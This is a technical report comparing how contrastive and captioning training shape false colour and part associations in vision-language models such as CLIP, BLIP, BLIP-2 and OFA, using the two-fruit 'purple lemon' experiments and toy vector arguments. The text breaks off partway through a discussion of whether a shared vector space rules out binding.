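# False associations between visual concepts in vision-language models: contrastive and captioning training compared

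## What are contrastive and captioning models, and what is a false association?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images paired with texts, mostly web pictures and the words published beside them. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, gave one such model, CLIP, a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant and had it choose a colour for each. CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the eggplant. CLIP had learned by matching images with texts, while other models learn by writing the text. This report examines whether that difference in training determines which errors of this kind a model makes.

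### False associations

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that changing one variable would not change the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and may still be useful for prediction.

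Machine-learning researchers worry more about how a model uses such a link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls it a "shortcut" when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation instead of the relevant features. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds tend to appear against water, so a bird classifier that relies on the background will often be right. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a signature in the picture happens to appear with one kind of bird.

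The purple lemon is a slightly different case. A model that has learned that eggplants are purple has learned something true, but it goes wrong when it uses that link to assign a colour to another object. "False association" will therefore mean a link learned from what usually occurs together and applied where it does not hold. This includes both the purple lemon and a caption that mentions a fork missing from the image because forks are usually found beside plates.

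### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a network to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does a given task. Three losses matter here.

The contrastive objective works on a whole batch of N image-text pairs at once. The model turns each image and each text into a vector of length one. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector, their cosine similarity, is the score sᵢⱼ of image i with text j. This gives an N × N table of scores with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss treats every row as a multiple-choice question (which text belongs to this image?) and every column likewise (which image belongs to this text?):

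L(contrastive) = −1/(2N) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. In an invented example, a photograph of a lemon has similarity 0.30 with "a lemon" and 0.20 with "an eggplant", the only other text in the batch. The true text gets a probability of 0.81 at τ = 0.07 and more than 0.999 at τ = 0.01. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, in which τ starts at 0.07 and is adjusted during training like any other parameter. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with one true text and 32,767 wrong ones.

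The matching objective takes one pair at a time. Image and text go through the network together, and a small classifier at the end puts out p(I,T), the probability that image I and text T belong together. With y = 1 for a true pair and y = 0 for a false one, the loss for each pair is

L(matching) = −[ y · log p(I,T) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(I,T)) ]

Most randomly chosen false pairs teach the model little because they are obvious mismatches, such as a photograph of a dog with a text about a bridge. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) therefore made a text more likely to be chosen as an image's false partner if its contrastive similarity to the image was high. BLIP and BLIP-2 adopted this method, so their matching training depends on their contrastive training to pick the hard cases.

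The captioning objective uses no false pairs. The model predicts each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) from the image and the tokens before it:

L(captioning) = −Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, I)

For the caption "a yellow lemon", the loss has one term for "a" given the image, one for "yellow" given the image and "a", and one for "lemon" given the image and "a yellow". During training, the model always receives the caption's actual earlier words rather than its own predictions, so a single pass through the network can compute all the terms.

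### Dual encoders and cross-attention

A loss can be used with more than one architecture, but some pairings are common. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares the two usual ones. A contrastive model is normally a dual encoder, in which one network reduces the image to a single vector, another does the same for the text, and the two vectors are combined only in a dot product at the end.

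A captioning model keeps many vectors for the image, one per patch. BLIP's smaller image encoder, for example, divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 196 patches. The part of the network that generates the text uses these patches through cross-attention. At each word position, it forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every patch. It converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix the patches' contents into the word's representation. A position that has to produce a colour for "lemon" can therefore put most of its weight on the patches that show the lemon, though the mechanism doesn't guarantee this.

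A head is the part of a model that produces one kind of output, such as a similarity score, a match decision or a caption. Both captioning heads and matching heads use cross-attention, although matching heads don't generate text. A difference between a contrastive head and a captioning head can therefore come from the loss or from the cross-attention.

### CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2 and OFA

OpenAI's CLIP is a purely contrastive dual encoder. Radford and colleagues trained it from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs. They searched public internet sources for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. They first tried captioning, but a transformer that predicted whole captions learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained.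 Replacing prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times as efficient. Because ImageNet assigns one label to each image, these results are little evidence of how well either kind of training handles pictures with two objects and two colours.

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce, combines all three objectives. It pairs an image encoder with a text transformer that runs in three modes. For the contrastive loss, the transformer encodes the text alone. For the matching loss, it adds cross-attention to the image. For the captioning loss, it keeps the cross-attention and hides the words still to come. The matching and captioning modes share all their parameters except the self-attention layers, which pass information between the words of the text.

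BLIP's captioning head is not an example of a model trained on captioning alone, because the contrastive and matching losses also trained the same image encoder and many of the same text layers. Captioning and matching both shaped the training data as well. The BLIP team fine-tuned one copy of the model to write captions for web images and another to discard texts that its matching head classified as not matching the images. They then trained a new model on the remaining texts and human-written captions.

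BLIP-2 joins two finished models. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, took an image encoder and a large language model and froze both, meaning that training left their parameters unchanged. Between them they put a small trainable module, the Q-Former, with 188 million parameters. It holds 32 learned query vectors, which collect information from the image by cross-attention. Training has two stages:

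- In the first stage, of 250,000 steps, the Q-Former works with the image encoder alone and learns from the contrastive, matching and captioning losses together.
- In the second stage, of 80,000 steps, a linear layer converts the 32 output vectors into the input format of the language model, where they stand in front of the text like 32 extra words. Only the next-word loss applies. The language model is either OPT or FlanT5.

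Every version of BLIP-2 uses an image encoder that was trained contrastively. One option, ViT-L/14, comes directly from CLIP. The other, ViT-g/14, comes from EVA-CLIP. In *EVA*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) first trained an encoder on 29.6 million images to reconstruct CLIP's features for hidden parts of the picture, then used it to initialise the image encoder of a new CLIP model, which they trained contrastively. The FlanT5 version of BLIP-2 that Yamada and colleagues tested uses ViT-g/14. A language model generates its answers, but receives the picture only as 32 vectors derived from the contrastively trained encoder.

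OFA ("One For All"), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), turns every task into an instruction and an answer made of tokens. These tokens can represent words, positions in the image or pieces of the image itself. One encoder-decoder network learns every task without a contrastive objective, using the captioning loss given above, except that the prediction also depends on the instruction.

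The name "captioning model" undersells what OFA practised. Five of its eight pretraining tasks combine images and language:

- captioning the image;
- answering questions about it;
- replying "Yes" or "No" to whether a text describes it, where the false texts are random substitutes;
- giving the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes (visual grounding);
- describing a region from its coordinates (grounded captioning).

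The remaining three tasks are object detection, filling in the missing middle of an image, and filling gaps in plain text. None of the other three models trained on answering questions about pictures or matching phrases to image regions, so OFA's results may partly reflect these tasks as well as its loss.

| Model | Training data | Training tasks | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 400 million web image-text pairs | Contrastive | None |
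| BLIP (2022) | 14 million images, or 129 million with the web dataset LAION; partly machine-written captions | Contrastive, matching, captioning | Image encoder trained on ImageNet; text side from the language model BERT |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | The same 129 million images; partly machine-written captions | Stage 1: contrastive, matching, captioning. Stage 2: next-word prediction | Frozen CLIP or EVA-CLIP image encoder; frozen OPT or FlanT5; Q-Former from BERT |
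| OFA (2022) | 15.25 million samples for captioning and matching, 2.92 million for question answering, 3.20 million for regions, 3.00 million for detection; 36.27 million unlabelled images; 140 GB of text | Eight tasks, all as token generation | A pretrained language model (BART for the Base and Large sizes) |

No two rows differ in the objective alone.

### How a head chooses among answers

OFA is the only one of the models that was pretrained to answer questions about images. For the others, researchers turn the question into candidate sentences, which the model scores. For example, Yamada and colleagues completed "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with red, yellow, purple, green or orange.

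A contrastive head compares the image vector with the five text vectors and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. The text vectors do not depend on the image, so the model can reuse them for the next image. A matching head has to process each of the five sentences together with the image, and it picks the sentence with the highest probability of a match.

For a captioning head the natural score is the likelihood of the sentence given the image, which is the product of its next-word probabilities:

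P(T | I) = Πₖ P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, I)

Every extra word multiplies in another number below one, so long sentences would lose merely by being long. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, who compared all three of BLIP's heads on the same texts, correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the m tokens:

score(T, I) = exp( (1/m) · Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, I) )

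The five lemon sentences are identical up to the colour, which is the last word. The probability of the shared words therefore cancels when the sentences are compared, and if each colour is a single token, only the colour's probability affects the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared words have a joint probability of 0.001, and that "yellow" then has probability 0.6 and "purple" 0.2. The sentences have probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002, the same three-to-one ratio as the colours alone. A likelihood also reflects how common a text is regardless of the picture, which complicates comparisons with the other two heads.

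OFA can generate its answer freely, but it may then produce a word that is not on the list. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a prefix tree, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that continue one of the permitted answers. OFA could also judge each sentence with "Yes" or "No", since it was trained on that task. Yamada and colleagues do not state how they made OFA or the captioning heads choose among the five colours. This omission matters because one model can give different answers under different procedures.

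### Multimodal models since 2023

All four models are old by the field's standards. Most current multimodal models still attach a pretrained image encoder to a language model, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), but developers now tend to keep training the encoder instead of freezing it. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP 2 image encoder that was trained further, followed by a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and then a Qwen3 language model. Brown and colleagues count SigLIP 2 as CLIP-style pretraining and put its training at 40 billion image-text samples. Such a system answers by predicting the next word, but its image encoder still comes from contrastive pretraining.

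Some developers no longer train an image encoder separately. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch together with the rest of the model, and a few models have no encoder and pass image patches directly to the language model. Qwen3.5 keeps an encoder, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as a model natively trained on mixed sequences of text, images and video.

Brown and colleagues tested whether pretraining the encoder separately helps. They trained every model from scratch on the same data, with a next-word loss on text tokens only, and held total compute equal. On visual question answering, an encoder with no separate pretraining stage did as well as encoders pretrained contrastively or on captions.

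## Why does CLIP say that the lemon is purple?

The lemon and the eggplant are one pair from a controlled experiment on CLIP. Yamada and colleagues released it in 2022. The final version, with Tang as first author, appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a language processing conference.

### The two-fruit test

The team used pictures of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable on a white background: banana, broccoli, carrot, cherry, corn, cucumber, eggplant, lemon, orange, plum, pomegranate, strawberry and tomato. They made 494 images by placing two randomly chosen pictures of different kinds side by side. For each image, CLIP chose one of the five colour words to complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the … is", with the name of one of the two objects in the gap. For pictures of a single fruit, the team wrote "the object" instead of the fruit's name. Random guessing would be right 20%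 of the time.

CLIP was almost always right about an object's colour when the image showed one object, but it did worse than random guessing when there were two. A model that detected both colours but could not match them to the objects would still be right about half the time. To find out why CLIP did worse, Yamada and colleagues counted how often it gave the colour of the other object, which this report calls the swapped-answer rate. That rate was 0.932, while the share of correct answers, or two-object accuracy, was 0.011. The team named the tendency to swap colours concept association bias (CAB).

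CLIP still picked the purple lemon with high confidence when the only choices were "yellow lemon" and "purple lemon", so the long sentence was not the cause. The main experiments used a convolutional image encoder, ResNet50-x4, but the pattern was the same with ViT-B/16, a transformer.

The published numbers don't quite agree. The caption of this experiment's chart gives a swapped-answer rate of 80%, while the value of 0.932 comes from a table further on. The 80% was already in the 2022 version, and *On the Bias of CLIP for Object-Attribute Recognition* (Yamada, Tang and Yildirim, March 2023) repeated it. The team added the table later, when they compared other models, so the two numbers probably come from separate runs, perhaps with different image encoders.

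Leaving out pairs that share a colour would also affect the swapped-answer rate, but in the wrong direction to explain the difference between the two figures. About 15% of the possible pairs among the 13 kinds match in colour, such as a cherry and a tomato. For these pairs, the same answer counts as both correct and swapped, so leaving them out would lower the rate. The table apparently does leave them out, since a model that got them right would otherwise have a two-object accuracy of about 0.15 from these pairs alone. Whether the swapped-answer rate is 80% or 93%, the other object's colour is by far the most common answer.

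### Fruit in the wrong colours

If CLIP labels the lemon purple because it has learned that eggplants are purple, the effect should disappear when the eggplant is some other colour. Yamada and colleagues tested this with pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. They generated one set with Stable Diffusion and made another by recolouring the original pictures.

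With a single object, CLIP named the unnatural colour correctly about 80% of the time, so it could recognise the colours. With two objects, it gave the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. The strong preference for the wrong object's colour was gone, leaving a nearly even split between the two. The eight-point gap is weak evidence of any preference. If the set were as large as the natural one, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

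CLIP therefore has two separate problems. It fails at binding, which means assigning each attribute to the object that has it, and this failure alone would leave it right about half the time. The learned link between eggplants and purple then makes the error nearly certain. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, in which the swapped-answer rate also fell with unnatural colours, from 0.867 to 0.361.

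### The bag-of-concepts explanation

Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles an image as a "bag of concepts", a list of the things and properties in it with no record of which go together, and handles a sentence the same way. The best sentence is then the one whose concepts cover as much of the image as possible. For the lemon and the eggplant, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The image contains four concepts: lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple.
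2. The word "lemon" in the sentence covers the lemon. It also covers yellow, because CLIP has learned that lemons are yellow.
3. Eggplant and purple are left over.
4. Completing the sentence with "yellow" adds nothing that "lemon" had not already covered. Completing it with "purple" covers the purple and, because eggplants are usually purple, partly covers the eggplant as well.
5. "The color of the lemon is purple" therefore matches the whole picture better than the true sentence does.

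The second step assumes that the word "lemon" alone implies yellow for CLIP. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2025), in *Hues and Cues*, tested something close to this with a board game in which players match words to 480 coloured squares. They gave CLIP 34 words and compared its five best-matching colours for each with the choices of six people. For lemon, aubergine (eggplant), banana, tomato and cucumber, CLIP's colours did not differ significantly from the human ones. They did differ significantly for nine words, including "apple", for which CLIP preferred green and people preferred red. Six people are too few to establish close agreement, but the result fits the assumption.

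The same reasoning applies to the unnatural colours. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, "lemon" covers the lemon but not the red. Red, green and eggplant are left over, and "red" and "green" each cover one of them, so neither has an advantage. "Purple" should also be somewhat likely, since it is linked to the uncovered eggplant. But the two colours in the picture made up 95% of the answers, so a visible colour evidently affects the answer much more than one that is only associated with an object.

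In a further test, Yamada and colleagues added the names of the fruits and vegetables to the list of permitted answers, so that CLIP could complete the sentence with "eggplant" as well as "purple". CLIP chose object names much more often than colours, even though they make no sense as answers to a question about colour. The explanation predicts this, because "eggplant" describes the leftover eggplant better than "purple" does. CLIP appears to use the colour as a substitute when the name isn't available.

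### Changing the wording and the layout

If CLIP ignores how the words of a sentence fit together, then changing the sentence's structure should make little difference. Yamada and colleagues tried the bare words "[object] [color]", the reversed sentence "The color of [color] is [object]", and "This prompt is random [object] [color]", and the bias remained fairly stable in all three. Even with "The color of [object] is not [color]", CLIP still favoured the other object's colour, as though the "not" were absent.

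This affects CLIPScore, which rates a machine-written caption by its CLIP similarity to the image. When the team shuffled either the nouns or all the words in human-written texts, CLIPScore hardly changed, while measures that compare a caption with human reference captions did. For example, "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" got almost the same CLIPScore.

The bias was also about as strong with one object above the other, with the two placed diagonally, and with one large and one small. The result for size is surprising because *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) later found that CLIP's image vectors emphasise large objects near the centre. The paper broke the vectors down into weighted concepts. In one example, "dog" dropped out of the highly weighted concepts when the dog moved from the centre of the picture to the edge.

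The two findings may be compatible. When the objects are side by side, both are off-centre, so neither has an advantage of position. A large eggplant might make CLIP more likely to answer "purple" when asked about a small lemon, and less likely to answer "yellow" when asked about the eggplant. These effects could cancel out when averaged over both kinds of question, and the team published only the average for each layout.

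### Parts of objects and everyday photographs

Colour is not the only attribute that goes astray. Yamada and colleagues took 356 images from Rel3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes with two objects each, and chose eight objects that have a characteristic part:

- person and clothes;
- camera and lens;
- plant and leaves;
- car and wheel;
- cat and tail;
- computer and screen;
- bed and sheet;
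- gun and trigger.

CLIP had to complete sentences such as "In this picture, the plant has …" with one of the eight parts. It again tended to choose the part that belonged to the other object. The bias was smaller when the candidate words were less strongly associated with the objects.

All these pictures are artificial, so the team also tested whether the bias matters in ordinary photographs. They had CLIP answer the colour questions in VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about real images, by choosing among 13 colour words. They then inspected by hand the images behind 100 randomly chosen wrong answers, and judged that the bias had caused about half of the errors. For example, CLIP chose "black" as the colour of a banana in an image that also showed black-and-white portraits.

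That estimate of one half is much less certain than the results with fruit, which came from controlled pairs with only two colours, each belonging to a known object. In a cluttered photograph, nearly any wrong colour will belong to something in the scene, so an error with a different cause can look like concept association.

### Could the more striking colour simply win?

One such cause is salience. CLIP may match an image with whichever colour stands out most, and purple may stand out more than yellow. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) show that salience affects CLIP's output. They generated 440,000 images, each showing a single plain shape on a plain background, using eight shapes and 11 colours, and had CLIP match each image with a colour word.

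When one part of the image was coloured and the other was black, white or grey, CLIP usually named the colour of the coloured part. Given only the colour words, it named the shape's colour 91% of the time for a coloured shape on a black, white or grey background. For a black, white or grey shape on a coloured background, it named the background's colour more than 99% of the time. Even with the prompt "The color of the object is …", it still gave the background's colour 99.8% of the time. Size also affected the answer. When both parts were coloured and the text mentioned neither the shape nor the background, CLIP named the colour of the background, usually the larger area, 79% of the time.

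Little of this applies to the lemon. Yellow and purple are not among the colours CLIP is weak on, which are grey, black and white. When the shape and the background were both coloured, CLIP usually chose the colour of whichever one the sentence mentioned (83% of the time for the shape and 81% for the background).

CLIP's answer also changed with the question. It was "purple" for the lemon and "yellow" for the eggplant, which no fixed ranking of colours can produce. If purple simply stood out more, CLIP would answer "purple" for both. It would be wrong about the lemon and right about the eggplant, and its accuracy over many such questions would be near 50%, not the roughly 1% observed.

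Another experiment by Yamada and colleagues shows that CLIP's answer depends heavily on whether the sentence names the object. With the sentence "The color is …", which names no object, CLIP chose the colour of the fruit on the left 62% of the time. They attribute the excess over half to pairs in which both fruits have the same colour. Without a name in the sentence, then, CLIP does not choose one fruit's colour much more often than the other's. When the sentence names the lemon, CLIP tends not to choose yellow. The picture is the same in both cases, so its appearance can't easily explain the difference.

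Salience could still explain some of the other results. Yamada and colleagues concluded that CLIP picks between the two colours at random when the colours are unnatural. But a model that always chose the more striking colour, whichever object the question was about, would also score about half correct and half swapped, so we can't distinguish the two behaviours from the averages.

The same doubt applies to the errors on VQA-v2. Suppose a photograph shows a grey cat on a red sofa and CLIP says that the cat is red. A human inspector could well count this as concept association, although the weakness with grey that Arias and colleagues found would be enough to explain it. The banana is a better example of the bias because CLIP chose black over yellow, the opposite of what salience predicts.

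Arias and colleagues also showed CLIP the names of colours, each written in a different colour on a white background. When asked for the colour of the lettering, CLIP gave the written word in 81% of cases and the actual colour in 17%. Labels or signs in an image can therefore also lead to wrong colours, although the fruit pictures contain no text.

### Shapes that have no typical colour

Fruits have usual colours, so CLIP may associate even a red lemon with yellow. Cubes and spheres have no usual colour, so images of them can test how well CLIP performs when learned associations neither help nor hinder it. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and had CLIP pick the right description from five.

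With one object in the picture, CLIP was right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on which colours and shapes were in the set. With two, the researchers made the choice harder by including wrong answers that paired the colour of one object with the shape of the other. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the correct answer might be "red cube", and the wrong ones would include "yellow cube", "red sphere" and two random answers. Accuracy fell to 27% and 31% on two of the sets, and to 7% on a third that tested only brown cubes and green cylinders.

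A model that recognised every colour and shape but could not tell which colour went with which shape would narrow the five options to three and guess, scoring 33%. Two of CLIP's three scores are close to that. Its errors also fit this explanation, since only the colour was wrong in 53% of them, only the shape in 45%, and both in under 2%. The very low score on the third set suggests that CLIP is also biased towards some combinations, even among plain shapes.

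Lewis and colleagues found the same kind of failure with positions. Given a picture of a cube to the left of a cylinder and descriptions such as "cube left of cylinder" and "cylinder left of cube", CLIP never chose one that mentioned a shape not in the picture. All its errors either swapped the two shapes or reversed the relation between them.

### Is the information missing or only out of reach?

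These results all come from comparing an image with a text, so they don't show whether CLIP's image vector lacks information about which colour goes with which object, or contains that information but the comparison doesn't use it.

Yamada and colleagues leaned towards the view that CLIP does not represent each object separately. To name the colour of the fruit on the left, they averaged only the vectors of the patches in the left half of the image. Accuracy should have risen if those patches described that fruit, but it fell from 42% with all patches to 21%, about the level of guessing. The team inferred that information about the left-hand fruit had spread into the right half. However, CLIP is trained to match only the final image vector with text, so an average of some patch vectors may just be unsuitable for comparison with a sentence.

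In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, for each kind of object to read that object's colour from CLIP's final image vector alone. They then tested the classifiers on combinations of colour and object not seen in training. On pictures of two simple shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time, against 12% for guessing. Classifiers trained the same way on text vectors were right every time.

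But when CLIP had to choose between the true caption for each of those pictures and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time (chance is 50%). To check that the classifiers weren't relying on lists of concepts alone, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers trained on those encoders' image vectors reached only 66%.

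So "bag of concepts" describes fairly well how CLIP matches images with texts, but its vectors also contain information about which concepts belong together. The image vector records that the cube is red and the text vector records that "red" goes with "cube", but they encode this in different ways. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports that the vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, but that CLIP has no simple general rule for building an object's vector from its colour and shape. The image and text encoders are therefore unlikely to produce matching vectors for combinations absent from their training data.

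## Why might the two objectives lead to different errors?

We can better judge whether the contrastive objective causes CLIP's poor binding by working out what a model would learn if it met each objective perfectly.

### What would a perfect model learn?

Suppose a contrastive model has to find the caption of image I among N texts. The true caption comes from P(T | I), the distribution of texts that people write for that image. The others belong to randomly chosen images, so they come from P(T), the distribution of texts overall. P(T) is the language prior, which is how probable a text is before anyone considers the image. *OODBench* (2026) derives the best possible score from Bayes' theorem. The reasoning runs as follows:

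1. If text j is the true caption, the probability of drawing this particular set of texts is P(Tⱼ | I) multiplied by P(Tₖ) for each of the other texts.
2. That equals P(Tⱼ | I) / P(Tⱼ) multiplied by P(Tₖ) for all N texts.
3. The second factor is the same whichever text is the true one, so only the ratio P(Tⱼ | I) / P(Tⱼ) matters.
4. The probability that text j is the true caption is its ratio divided by the sum of all N ratios.

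The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these. Since the model computes its probabilities from exp(s/τ), the ideal score satisfies

s(I,T)/τ = log [ P(T | I) / P(T) ] + a(I)

Here a(I) can be any quantity that depends only on the image, because it changes the score of every text by the same amount. This covers the half of the loss for picking a text for each image. The half for picking an image for each text leads to the same logarithm plus a term that depends only on the text. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) shows that both halves reach their minimum together when the extra term is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the text, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance.

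The division by P(T) follows from the task. A common text is also common among the wrong options, so favouring it does not help a model pick the right one.

If the false pairs are random, the matching objective has the same solution apart from a constant, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows for yes-or-no losses in general. BLIP and BLIP-2 favour hard false pairs, so the text's frequency among those pairs replaces P(T) in the ratio.

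In captioning, each term of the loss is lowest when the model's probability for the next word equals the word's true frequency, given the image and the words so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives P(T | I), whose logarithm has two parts:

log P(T | I) = log [ P(T | I) / P(T) ] + log P(T)

The first part is the ideal contrastive score. The two objectives therefore differ, for a perfect model, by the language prior.

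### When does the language prior change the answer?

The following invented numbers describe a photograph of a green lemon in poor light:

| Text | P(T \| I) | P(T) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow lemon" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| "green lemon" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

A captioning model that picks the more likely text answers "yellow", while a contrastive model that picks the text with the higher ratio answers "green". The picture favours green by 20 to 3, or nearly 7 to 1. But the text "yellow lemon" is ten times as common as "green lemon", which makes yellow more likely overall by 1.5 to 1. In better light, the picture might favour green by 100 to 1. Green would then be more likely by 10 to 1 even with the prior included, and both models would answer "green". A perfect captioning model makes this kind of error only where the visual evidence is weaker than the prior.

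Favoring a text because it was common in training is an error only in some situations. Lin and colleagues argue that the likelihood P(T | I) is the right score when texts are as common in use as they were in training, and that the ratio P(T | I)/P(T) is right when all the texts are equally likely. The likelihood would therefore suit photographs of lemons in a supermarket, and the ratio would suit a test with as many green lemons as yellow ones.

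The ratio can also overrate rare texts. Suppose that "unripe citrus fruit" has a probability of 0.0002 for this photograph and 0.000005 overall. Its ratio is 40, which is higher than the ratio for "green lemon", although people would write "unripe citrus fruit" a hundred times less often.

### Why doesn't contrastive training teach binding?

The missing prior can't explain why CLIP calls the lemon purple. People who write "purple lemon" are presumably describing purple lemons, so a picture of a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant should have a much higher ratio with "yellow lemon", even though "purple lemon" is rarer and dividing by its small P(T) raises its ratio. A perfect contrastive model would answer "yellow", so CLIP's error must come from how it falls short of that ideal.

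One explanation is that contrastive training barely penalizes a model for poor binding. Poor binding increases the loss only when a batch contains a text with the same words attached to different objects. For a picture captioned "a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant", that text would be "a purple lemon and a yellow eggplant", which hardly anyone writes. The other texts in the batch are about unrelated subjects such as weddings, cars and football, so the model can rule them out using only a list of the concepts in the picture.

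Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, tested how well models can match images with captions using only a list of the concepts in them. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, so that "the grass is eating the horse" became "eating the grass horse the", and had CLIP and three other models match them with the images. In another version, they cut the images into rows, columns or nine patches and shuffled those. Most of the models lost little accuracy. Contrastive training also consists of matching captions with images, so the researchers call ignoring word order a "high-reward strategy".

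CLIP's training batches were much larger than these test sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images, so the batches were more likely to contain confusable captions. However, *SuperCLIP* (2025) points out that rare concepts are unlikely to appear together even in a batch of 16,000 or more.

A rough calculation shows how small the incentive to learn binding could be. Suppose one text in ten million is the swapped version of a given caption (this number is invented). With batches of 32,768 pairs, an image would then appear alongside the swapped version of its caption about once in 300 batches. In such a batch, a model that rules out every other text but can't tell the caption from its swapped version has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on that image. Averaged over all batches, ignoring binding adds about 0.002 to the loss. Guessing at random among all the texts in the batch would give a loss of 10.4.

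If this explanation is right, adding swapped captions to the batches should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with such captions and with similar images. In one of their tests, the model must choose between a correct description, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a version with the adjectives swapped. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on this test from 62% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The improvement supports the explanation, but the remaining errors suggest that missing examples aren't the only cause. Training from scratch might achieve more, since the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on a fairly small dataset.

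Choosing the most similar text already in the batch is a weaker remedy, because the batch rarely contains a swapped caption. BLIP was trained this way but still preferred "the grass is eating the horse" with a probability of 81%.

### How can adding up concepts make a lemon purple?

Weak incentives explain why CLIP might guess between yellow and purple, but not why it prefers purple. A small model with invented vectors shows how that preference can arise when one vector must represent a whole picture and another a whole sentence.

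Let each concept be an arrow in a plane, and let an image or text be the sum of its concepts. Lemon and yellow nearly always occur together, so give both the vector (1, 0). Give eggplant and purple the vector (0, 1). The picture contains all four, so its vector points in the direction (1, 1). The two texts compare with it as follows:

- "Yellow lemon" is (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), and its cosine similarity to the picture is 0.71.
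- "Purple lemon" is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and its cosine similarity is 1.0.

The false text scores higher because its embedding points in the same direction as that of the whole picture, while the true text describes the lemon twice and omits the eggplant. This numerical example illustrates Yamada and colleagues' bag-of-concepts explanation.

Now the lemon is red and the eggplant is green, and lemon, eggplant, red and green each have an independent direction. The picture is (1, 1, 1, 1), "red lemon" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "green lemon" is (1, 0, 0, 1). Both captions have a cosine of 0.71 with the picture, so the choice between them is random, which is close to what CLIP did with unnatural colours.

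Normalisation, which scales every vector to length one, affects the result. Without it, the dot product of the picture (1, 1) with either (2, 0) or (1, 1) is 2, so even the natural colours give a tie. "Yellow lemon" has the longer vector because its two concepts reinforce each other, and dividing by length removes that advantage.

Real associations are weaker than this. Let c be the cosine between a fruit and its usual colour, with everything else independent. The true text then always has a similarity of 0.71 to the picture, and the false text has

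similarity("purple lemon") = √( (1 + c) / 2 )

This is 0.71 when c is 0, 0.87 when c is 0.5 and 1.0 when c is 1, so any positive association makes the wrong answer score higher. The temperature magnifies the gap. At τ = 0.01, a c of just 0.1 favours "purple lemon" by about 30 to one. The formula also agrees with the finding that the bias shrinks when the words are less strongly associated.

The model is too simple if taken literally. With pure addition, a red lemon beside a green eggplant has the same vector as a green lemon beside a red eggplant, so no classifier could determine from that vector which object is red. But Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could usually do this with CLIP's real image vectors.

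### Does a shared vector space rule out binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that changing the training alone cannot fix the problem. They claim to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them.

The vector for a picture of two objects should be similar to each of those objects' vectors and dissimilar to all others. If the vectors of all the objects under consideration add up to roughly zero, the vector that best achieves this is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length one.

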